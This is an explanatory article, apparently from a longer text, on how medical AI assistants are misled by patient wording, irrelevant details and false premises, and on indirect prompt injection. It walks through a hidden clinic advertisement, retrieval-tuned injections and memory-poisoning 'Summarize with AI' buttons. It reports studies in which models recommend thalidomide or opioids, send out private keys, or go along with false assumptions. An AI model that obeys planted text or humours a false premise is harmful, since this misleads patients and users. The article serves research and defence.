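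*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested larger changes than typos. A model retold 1,000 exam cases in three ways: as a clinician would, as a patient preoccupied with money and work, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Three physicians checked a sample and found no missing or altered facts. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose a diagnosis, test or treatment from a list.

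The models got 63.5% right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the money-and-work voice and 53.1% in the family-and-tradition voice. On average, the two patient voices led to about 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between voices was no smaller for them.

In one case, the clinical text described a patient with a form of dementia as having "no hallucinations", while the patient's version was "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models chose the right disease when given the clinical text, but eight of eleven chose a different dementia, whose hallmark is visual hallucinations, when given the patient's words. They seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and missed the negation.

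The retellings in patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that neither the length nor the added details explained the gap. But they generated the patients' versions with more randomness, so they don't claim that voice alone caused it.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. The gap halved when the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical note and then answered from the note alone. In the warfarin prompt, such a note might read "Takes warfarin. Knee pain for one week. Asks whether ibuprofen is safe." But the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, and they got about a fifth of the patient-voice questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly.

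Tone may matter less than content or format. *Green Shielding* (2026) added an urgent, anxious sentence to exam cases or retold them in the first person. Both changed the models' performance, but by less than changes to content or format did.

### Details that have nothing to do with the question

People also mention irrelevant details. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each question in a set based on US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o wrote each sentence using a medical term from one of the question's wrong answers.

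In one case, a boy had painful urination and red urine, and the question was which kind of virus was responsible. The added sentence was a joke about a mystery novel with a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o described the joke as a hint and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, despite noting that this virus isn't usually linked to urinary infections. In another case, a drowsy man's aunt mentioned a friend who carries candy for low blood sugar, and GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

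Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of remark. Commercial models lost a little under 4% on average and general open models nearly 11%. Models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the steadiest. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

Giving the models relevant excerpts from a standard medical textbook also made most of them less accurate. The effect ranged from a 10.3% loss in accuracy to a 1.9% gain. Models that lost more accuracy from the pointless sentences tended to lose more from the excerpts, but the link was weak.

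This test is probably harsher than real life. Nearly every detail in an exam question is there for a reason, so a model that treats each sentence as a clue will usually do well. The added sentences also suggested one of the wrong answer choices, and an advice assistant isn't given answer choices.

Still, a model could make a similar mistake in the warfarin case. If someone writes, "My mum takes warfarin and can't have ibuprofen. Is it OK for my knee?", the model might warn the user as if they took warfarin themselves. A good answer would attribute the warfarin to the mother and ask whether the user takes anything similar.

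### A disease that doesn't exist

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how models respond to false details by putting one invented disease, symptom or test into each patient case. According to Medical Economics (2025), physicians designed 300 cases and the researchers ran them on six models. An answer counted as an error if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

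Omar and colleagues found error rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average by a third, from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", which matches neither figure exactly.

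A caution helped here, but telling models to ignore irrelevant remarks did not help in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues. One explanation is that a model can notice that it has never met a disease by that name. It is harder to notice that a true detail is beside the point. (How well cautions work as a defence is a subject for a later section.)

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies this one as not mimicking real use, because the researchers added the false details on purpose. Patients get the names of tests and diagnoses wrong by accident, but probably in far fewer than all cases.

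### Questions built on a false assumption

More often, a person gets every name right and still asks the wrong question. For example, someone finds a bump under their arm and asks for the best lymphoma treatments, or a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to dig out a splinter. A doctor wouldn't answer either question as asked. The bump is probably harmless, and the toe needs an examination because infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes.

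Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 real questions of this kind from Reddit, each with a reply in which a verified clinician had corrected the assumption. They gave 100 of the questions to five models. GPT-5 judged whether each answer corrected a false assumption, and also whether it went along with the assumption anyway, for example by describing how to remove the splinter. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample.

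They then repeated the test with five retrieved passages in each prompt. The figures are percentages of the 100 questions:

| Model | Corrected the assumption | Corrected it, with retrieval | Went along with it | Went along with it, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 75 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 69 | 60 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 43 | 74 | 52 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 36 | 74 | 43 |
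| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 67 | 80 | 63 |

Without retrieval, GPT-5 corrected the assumption in 88 of 100 answers and went along with it in 73, so at least 61 answers did both. In the splinter example, it warned the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to approach the removal. Physicians reviewed ten answers that contained a correction and found that it took up 5% of the text or less in three of them.

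With retrieved passages in the prompt, all five models corrected fewer mistaken assumptions, but they also accepted fewer. Sambara and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the passages pulled the answers towards general information, away from both the person's mistake and their request. With 100 questions, a change of five percentage points is five answers, so the smaller differences may be chance. The drop in corrections for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, is too large to be chance.

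The researchers also gave each model a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply. The models then corrected at least one of them in 92% to 100% of answers, but GPT-5 still went along with them in 60% of answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. So recognising the mistake is only part of the problem. The researchers suggest that training rewards models for answering the question the user asked, which is the wrong thing to do here. They didn't check whether the models also "correct" people whose assumptions are sound.

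### The person's words also choose the passages

Because the program searches with the person's message, it can't use a fact that the message leaves out.

The table below shows this with invented embeddings of two numbers each. The first number roughly represents sore joints and painkillers, and the second represents bleeding risk. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings. The message that mentions warfarin is (0.8, 0.6), and the same message without the word is (1, 0). With the inner product described earlier, the warning list scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against the full message and 0.6 against the shorter one.

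| Passage | Embedding | Score if the message mentions warfarin | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the dosing leaflet | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| B, the warning list | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| C, the clinic's promotional page | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A page of knee exercises | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | 0.96 |

If the program keeps the top three results, it retrieves B, A and C for the full message. For the shorter message, it retrieves the clinic's page first, then the leaflet and the exercise page, but not the warning list.

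That makes the omission more serious. If B were in the prompt, its last line might lead the model to include a question about whether the person takes a blood thinner. Without B, nothing in the prompt mentions blood thinners, and the model would have to produce that question without a cue. People often leave out a medicine because they don't know it matters, so the people who most need the warning may be the least likely to retrieve it.

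A false assumption can steer the search in a similar way. If a person writes, "A few ibuprofen are fine with warfarin, so how many can I take a day?", they are asking about dose, and the dosing leaflet contains an exact answer. A web search might also return a page that repeats their belief. An assistant could then warn about bleeding but still add "no more than six tablets in 24 hours", which Sambara and colleagues would count as going along with the assumption.

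The wording of a question can assume that a claim is true. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, distinguish "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" from "How does X cause Y?", which assumes that X causes Y. A search for pages similar to the second question will tend to favour pages that explain the supposed cause. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, studied searches on subjects such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures. They argue that retrieval-augmented systems can leave out important sources and reinforce a patient's misconceptions even when every sentence in the answer is accurate.

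Wording still has some effect when the passages stay the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials with either a positive or a negative question, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The change in phrasing therefore lowered agreement by about four points, and ordinary randomness accounted for far more of the disagreement.

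The gap grew to nearly eight points in four-turn conversations where the person asked how well the treatment works, cited a friend's experience, and ended by announcing a decision. Plain language did no worse than technical language. Yun and colleagues point out that this might change in a live system, where a plainly worded question could retrieve different documents.

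## How can a retrieved passage give the model orders?

The harmful passages so far have all given the model bad information, but a passage can also contain instructions for the model. The clinic claims on its promotional page (C) that ibuprofen is a safe first step, and someone who knows about warfarin can see what is wrong with that. Suppose the clinic adds a sentence, addressed to AI assistants instead of the patient, asking them to recommend the clinic. This request makes no claim about ibuprofen or knees, so a reader can't disprove it with a medical reference.

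A program can't find such requests just by looking for commands, because ordinary advice contains many commands too. The warning list (B) begins "Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen", and C already contains "Start today, then book a free assessment at our clinic". Both address the patient, but a good assistant has reason to pass on only B's.

The same text can also change from information to instruction when the user's request changes. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an outsider who emails a company to ask when its next model will come out. If an employee has asked an assistant to summarise new emails, the question is only something to report. If the employee has asked it to answer them, the question becomes an instruction to reveal the date, and following it may break a developer's rule against sharing project details. The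 paper therefore gives each message m an instruction part $\psi_I(m, c)$ and a data part $\psi_D(m, c)$, both of which depend on the surrounding context c. So a builder collecting documents can't settle in advance which sentences on a page are instructions and which are data.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the system fetched, such as a web page, and the user usually doesn't know it is there.

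Several people noticed the direct form in 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May. Ten days later, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack". In September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 had to translate a text containing an instruction to write a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 wrote the joke phrase, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks.

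The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name now in use, though Willison has since credited the Twitter user with coining it four months earlier. Within days, Twitter users attacked a recruitment company's bot that replied to posts about remote work. They embarrassed the company by getting the bot to reveal its instructions and post a mock threat.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the user is a victim, in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker puts text in a page that a search is likely to return, and may use ordinary search-engine tricks to raise its ranking. Microsoft's assistant, Bing Chat, could at the time read the page open in a user's browser, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected it even when the user couldn't see them. They list false summaries, hidden sources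 and undisclosed advertising among the possible effects.

These demonstrations used Bing Chat and test applications, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Website owners have since taken up the idea. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,000 such texts on live sites, most of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

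### From the clinic's page to the answer

The clinic adds its sentence to the end of the knee-pain paragraph in white text on a white background, so patients see the same page as before.

A program then collects the page for the document store. Many such programs keep the words and discard the colours, so the hidden sentence becomes ordinary text. A program that kept only visible text would drop it. The collecting program splits the page into passages of up to, say, 1,000 characters, long enough to hold both the clinic's short paragraph and the hidden sentence.

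Next, the program embeds the passage. The new sentence moves the embedding slightly away from knees and painkillers. If the invented embeddings from the previous section get a third number, for talk about AI assistants, the user's message becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), and C changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.96, 0, 0.28). C's score falls from 0.80 to 0.77, but it is still the third result because the page of knee exercises scores 0.60.

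If the splitter had put the new sentence into its own passage, that passage's embedding might have been close to (0, 0, 1). The passage would then have scored about 0 for a question about knees, and the search would not have retrieved it. The request reaches the model because it shares a passage with ordinary text about knees. The search doesn't check whether a passage contains a request.

The template then produces this prompt, with square brackets standing in for the parts that don't matter here and for the planted sentence:

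```
Answer the person's question using the passages below. If the passages do not help, tell the person that you do not know.

Passages:
[the warning list]

[the dosing leaflet]

Knee pain holding you back? Ibuprofen is a safe first step for sore knees. Start today, then book a free assessment at our clinic. [a sentence asking AI assistants to recommend this clinic]

Person's message:
I take warfarin and my knee has hurt for a week. Is it safe to take ibuprofen?

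Advice:
```

The planted sentence is now directly above the person's message. The developer instructs the model to use the passages but doesn't mention requests inside them. If the program sends the passages and the question in one user message, as many do, the role tag marks the clinic's sentence as the user's own text.

The model may ignore the request, or it may tell the user that one of the pages contains a request aimed at AI assistants. It may instead warn correctly about bleeding and then suggest a free assessment at the clinic. That answer contains no medical error, and the suggestion looks helpful, but unless the model cites its sources, the user can't tell that the recommendation came from the clinic itself. In the worst case, the model favours everything on the clinic's page and plays down the bleeding warning too.

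### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

Willison compared prompt injection with an older problem in databases. Programs control many databases through a command language called SQL. A clinic's program might look up a patient by pasting the name from a form into a command:

```
select * from patients where name = 'Smith'
```

This works for Smith but not for O'Brien:

```
select * from patients where name = 'O'Brien'
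```

The database treats the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name and tries to process the rest as part of the command. Here that only causes an error, but in SQL injection an attacker deliberately types text that the database will run as a command.

Programmers have a reliable remedy, the parameterized query:

```
select * from patients where name = ?
```

The program sends this command and the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so no character in the name can change that structure.

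Willison wanted the same separation for language models, with the instruction in one slot and the data in others. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already took an instruction and an input separately, yet text in the input could still steer it. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer soon found a text that got past this too. Four days after his first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought that building a prompt with true parameters was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

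Role tags look like the parameters in a database query, but the chat template turns them into markers within a single sequence of tokens. No fixed rule, like the one a database applies to parameters, prevents the model from treating text after a tool tag as a command. Training only makes the model less likely to do so.

Another difference would remain even with better tags. A database can compare the characters in the name O'Brien without understanding it, but an assistant has to understand its passages and let them change the answer, or there would be no point in retrieving them. The developer wants the warning list to turn a "yes" into a "no" and the clinic's request to have no effect, but both act on the answer through the same computation.

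### Why removing line breaks protects an email

Email had a similar vulnerability with a simpler fix. An email begins with headers such as "To:" and "Subject:", each ending with a line break. Some websites' contact forms paste whatever a visitor types as the subject into these headers. If a visitor manages to include a line break, the mail software treats the text after it as a new header, which could add hundreds of recipients. Spammers can use this to send their mail through someone else's website.

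If the website removes all line breaks from the subject, this attack no longer works, because any list of recipients placed there stays part of the subject. The fix is effective because a written standard makes a line break the only way to start a new header.

A line break is one of many cues in a prompt. If a builder removed every line break from the clinic's page, the request would still be a complete sentence addressed to AI assistants. Removing the breaks can also erase the border between one text and the next, as in the stripped warfarin prompt. Stripping line breaks, which protects an email, could therefore make a prompt slightly less safe.

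A model has to infer the source of a text from its labels, position, tags and wording, and whoever writes a web page controls the wording. Researchers can measure how much the wording matters compared with the tags.

### Measuring whose text the model takes it for

Ye and colleagues built probes for this purpose. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to work out what comes next. A probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state h and estimates which role the token belongs to:

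$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

Here r is one of the roles, the sum runs over all roles, and the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$ come from fitting the probe to examples. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

In ordinary chats, the text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe fitted to chats could learn the style instead of the effect of the tags. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 stretches of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each one in five role tags in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. Because the words were the same under all five tags, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the hidden states.

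Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The user's text averaged 74% Userness with the correct tags in place and 75% with all the tags deleted. The probes had been trained only to detect tags, so the researchers conclude that the model represents "has a user tag" and "sounds like a user" in the same way.

They then set the two cues against each other. They took 200 real conversations and measured the text that people had written, once inside user tags and once inside tool tags, where a fetched web page would normally go. These are the averages in percent:

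| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags alone determined the scores, Userness in tool tags would be close to 0 and Toolness close to 100.

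People had written all of this text to a chatbot, so it sounded as much like a user as text can. A dosing leaflet sounds less like one, and the experiment gives no figure for leaflets. The clinic's planted sentence probably falls in between, because it asks an assistant for something, as users do, but appears in the middle of an advertisement.

A further experiment tested whether an agent is more likely to obey commands with higher Userness. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of dummy passwords to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different frames, which attributed it to the user, a tool, the assistant or nobody. They made 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the command's measured Userness. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time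 in the group with the highest.

Frames that attributed the command to the user might be more persuasive for some other reason, so the researchers also compared frames that named the same source. Userness still predicted success, and they estimated that each extra ten points of userness raised the odds that the agent would obey by about 80%.

The link between Userness and obedience therefore looks real, but the evidence comes from one fairly small model, one command and ten carrier pages. The evidence is also correlational, so a frame that resembles a chat message could raise both without one causing the other. Ye and colleagues note that they probed only four models and have not yet extended the work to larger ones.

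They also suggest, but did not test, that if tone can carry over from one role to another, an enthusiastic product page might make the assistant more enthusiastic and more inclined to recommend a purchase, even if the page contains no command. The clinic's original page, before anyone added a request, is that kind of text. If this happens, the line between passages that misinform and passages that give orders is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

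### Does the model mistake the source or rank it badly?

A model may follow a planted request because it mistakes the request for the user's, which is the explanation Ye and colleagues favour. Alternatively, it may recognise that the text came from a web page and obey anyway, because it wasn't trained firmly enough not to take orders from web pages. Builders can mark the source more clearly, which should help in the first case but do little in the second.

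The results in Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025) fit the ranking explanation. Zeng used probes to study conflicts between system text and user messages, and found signals of the conflict early in the model's processing. Internally, the models detected these conflicts more strongly than conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think, yet they consistently resolved only the social ones. So the models seem to have detected the conflict between developer and user but lacked a consistent way to resolve it.

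Kariyappa and Suh saw a similar gap in a small test on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. The system text said to answer only in English, and a later user message asked for a reply in French. With one unrelated exchange between the two, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. But when the researchers asked the model directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it identified the conflict almost every time. Answering that question is easier than raising the conflict unprompted while writing a reply, so the model may have detected the conflict only when asked about it.

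In their main study, Kariyappa and Suh used the written reasoning of three models to find where each failure began. A model could overlook an instruction, resolve the conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly in its reasoning and then break the rule in its answer. The most common failure depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. When Qwen3.6-35B failed in short conversations, it had mostly resolved the conflict wrongly. In longer ones, it increasingly overlooked the system's instruction. On the safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed somewhat more often as conversations grew longer, usually after reasoning correctly.

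These categories don't quite settle the question, because Kariyappa and Suh count both mistaking the source of an instruction and ranking the sources in the wrong order as resolving the conflict wrongly. They also acknowledge that a written chain of reasoning may leave out part of what the model computed. The conflicts in both their experiments, like Zeng's, were between the developer and the user, so we can't assume that a model treats a clinic's web page as it treats a user.

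Ye and colleagues tested the same kind of conflict in 160 cases where system text and user message disagreed. They used the balance between Userness and its counterpart for the system role to predict whether the user's instruction would win. Given one case where it won and one where it lost, the prediction would correctly identify the winning case 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The balance is a useful predictor, but other causes, including bad ranking, may also matter a good deal.

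To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check the probe's scores for planted requests that the model obeyed. If Toolness was high, the model recognized the text as tool output but gave it too much authority. If Userness was nearly always high, the model more likely mistook the text for the user's. The 2% success rate in the group with the lowest Userness supports the second explanation for gpt-oss-20b. But low Userness doesn't imply high Toolness, because the model could also take the text for its own.

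A stronger test would keep the text the same and change the model's hidden state directly, pushing it from "user" towards "tool". If the model then stopped following the instructions, that would show that mistaking the source is a cause of obedience, not just correlated with it. Zeng tried a related intervention with the signals from social cues, and it made the models follow instructions more, regardless of who gave them.

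*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a reason to choose carefully what to push. Its probes predicted from the hidden states whether the system or the user would win a conflict, with 93% to 97% accuracy on three models, but equally accurate probes pointed in different directions. A probe can therefore predict the outcome well without having found the signal that the model acts on, and this caution also applies to Userness.

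The clinic's sentence would suit such an experiment better than the command to send out passwords. A model may refuse the password command because it resembles attacks in its training data, whatever source the model assigns to it. A polite request to recommend a clinic resembles ordinary advertising, so whether the model follows it should depend more on the source the model assigns to it.

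## How often does planted text change the advice?

A planted sentence changes the advice only if it reaches the prompt and the model acts on it. Researchers often skip the first step by putting the text into the prompt themselves. They then report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the planted text changed the output as the attacker wanted. One such study found very high rates for medical advice.

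### Simulated conversations with patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. For each, they chose a harmful recommendation for the attack to produce, such as the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They ran every scenario on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), three times per model with the attack and three times without, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

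Each dialogue had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for a treatment, the researchers' program added hidden text to the patient's message before it reached the model. In the less serious scenarios, this text used details of the patient's case to make the product seem reasonable, and in the most serious ones it cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack counted as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

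The models recommended the treatment promoted by the planted text in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In the scenario closest to warfarin and ibuprofen, the patient took an antidepressant that reacts dangerously with the painkiller meperidine. All nine attacked dialogues in that scenario ended with a recommendation for meperidine.

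After the patient asked about safety in the fifth turn, the bad recommendation was still there in the sixth turn in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). The count was 31 of 36 for Gemini, 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for Claude. The attack doesn't account for all of this. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked dialogues still contained the recommendation, but 10 of 36 controls also contained a mildly inappropriate one.

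Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 dialogues (91.7%) for the most serious scenarios. But they list five scenarios in that group, which should give 45 dialogues, and they report 42 of 45 for the next most serious group, which has only four scenarios. The two results therefore look swapped. If so, the rate for the most serious scenarios is 93.3%, which doesn't change anything important.

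In October 2025 they also tested the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time using simulated malicious code in the browser to insert the hidden text before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None of the models recommended it in the controls. Five runs per model give only a rough estimate, since a model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about once in twenty tries. But the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 runs overall, which makes it very unlikely that these models usually resisted it.

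None of these dialogues involved retrieval. The hidden text was inside the patient's own message, as it would be if a malicious browser extension rewrote what the person typed. An attacker with that much access doesn't have to get a page into a search result. There was also no leaflet or warning list to counter the text, and no label marking it as coming from somewhere else. Some builders do paste retrieved passages into the user's turn. For their systems, the results are a fair warning of what could happen once a planted passage gets through, but they don't measure how often one would.

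The invented studies make the results even harder to interpret, because a model can base its advice on a fake guideline without following any planted instruction. Lee and colleagues published only a redacted template for one scenario, which is a reasonable precaution but makes it hard for outsiders to separate the two effects.

### The planted text has to win the search

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested the missing step, whether a search would retrieve the planted text. They picked 100 ordinary queries from each of 11 public collections that researchers use to compare search programs. Each collection had between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each query, they planted one text telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

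Alone, this text never reached the top five in any collection, because it had nothing to do with the questions. The researchers then added a short string of tokens to the front, tuned to bring its embedding close to that of one question. With five to ten tokens, the search returned the planted text nearly every time on seven of the collections. On two harder ones, about 15 tokens raised the rate above 80%. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

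A planted text p reaches the top five for a question q when

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) > s_5(q)$$

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings and $s_5(q)$ is the score of the fifth-best genuine document. Chang and colleagues found that this threshold explained the difficulty better than the size of the collection did. On a medical collection where the threshold averaged 0.64, the tuned text always got through. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the threshold averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. There are a great many good pages about ibuprofen, so a planted text about it would face strong competition, while a question about a rare disease or one town's clinics would probably be easier to capture.

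The attacker also has to guess the question and the embedding model. A string tuned on a small open model from Alibaba worked 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, but strings tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five results 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

"Never retrieved" describes a bare command with no relevant text around it. The clinic's request is in a passage about knee pain, so a search for help with a sore knee can still return it. The barrier should stop stray commands much better than it stops a line that a business adds to a page people would find anyway.

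Once the tuned text was in the prompt, most of the 11 open models tested answered "Yes" almost every time, and larger models were no safer. "Yes" would be a dangerous answer for someone asking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Chang and colleagues also planted a single email in a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, and the system sent out private access keys in about 80% of trials. They didn't test the answering step on any model as recent as GPT-5, so their findings about the search step are more likely to hold up over time.

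### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari and colleagues found the planted texts on live sites mentioned earlier by searching 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They checked the matches by hand and added cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers. In total, they found roughly 15,000 injections on 11,722 pages. In the web collection alone, about eight pages per million contained an injection.

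They sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots, for example by asking for a telltale word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
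| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of these come from people who object to automated copying of their sites. About one in ten resembles the clinic's request. This group includes demands for a positive review, requests that assistants cite the page as an authority, and recommendations of a job applicant. The true share may be higher, because a polite request to recommend a clinic needn't contain any of the usual phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses unusual wording. Many injections also stay up for a long time. Of the pages for which they found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

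Google scanned several editions of the same web archive and found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Some site owners had planted text to improve the answer, by asking assistants to add relevant context to their summaries. A health site could do the same to make sure a warning reaches readers, but a model that complied would still be following a stranger's instructions, just as it would with the clinic. Google also reports that malicious injections (attempts to steal data or destroy files) rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or a few thousand.

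Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted texts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when the page came as plain text, 1.1% when it came as HTML code or as a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% when it came as the server's raw response.

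Plain text, the format many document stores keep, lacks the markup that shows a sentence was hidden from readers. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the planted text in 8% of the plain-text runs. The figure for raw responses is low partly because in about a quarter of those runs the input was too long and the model produced no usable answer. The other formats may also understate the risk, since about half of all the injections were in a part of the server's response that browsers don't display and plain text leaves out. If the sample contained many of these, the model never saw them in the plain-text runs.

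In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Some companies bypass search and put text directly into a reader's AI assistant. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled message that asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

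The second request matters because many assistants now keep a memory across conversations. If the assistant stores the note, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. Suppose the person with the sore knee clicks such a button on the clinic's page and asks about ibuprofen a month later. Even if the search returns nothing from the clinic, the prompt could contain a line, apparently from the user, that names the clinic as an authority on knees.

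Microsoft says that every case involved a legitimate business and that free tools make the buttons easy to add, but it doesn't say how often the buttons work. Its examples of harm, such as an executive who picks a supplier on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells security software and its own assistant, and the page promotes both. The 50 prompts are good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' advice, but they are little evidence of how much that advice has changed.

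### Current assistants reading a live page

In the most recent test of consumer products, *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, the search marketing trade site Search Engine World invented a brand of earbuds and published a fake review page for it. In text invisible to human readers, the site asked AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code. It also included a visible, unsupported claim that the battery fails after about three months. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the testers gave each of 12 assistants a link to its own copy of the page and asked what a buyer should know.

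Nine assistants opened the page, according to the server's records. Mistral obeyed the hidden line and reproduced the code. Claude, Grok and Kimi refused and told the user about the attempt. The other five neither obeyed the line nor mentioned it. A business that hides such a line in its page could lead an assistant to warn customers about the page.

The plain claim about the battery influenced the assistants more than the order did. Eight assistants based their answers on the page. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the claim as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek repeated it but cautioned that it was unverified.

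The testers ran nearly every assistant only once, using a line openly addressed to AI systems. An assistant that obeyed 30% of the time would pass a single run 70% of the time, so these results don't show that the other eight are safe. The testers expect that an instruction placed within ordinary prose would be harder to resist, but they didn't try one.

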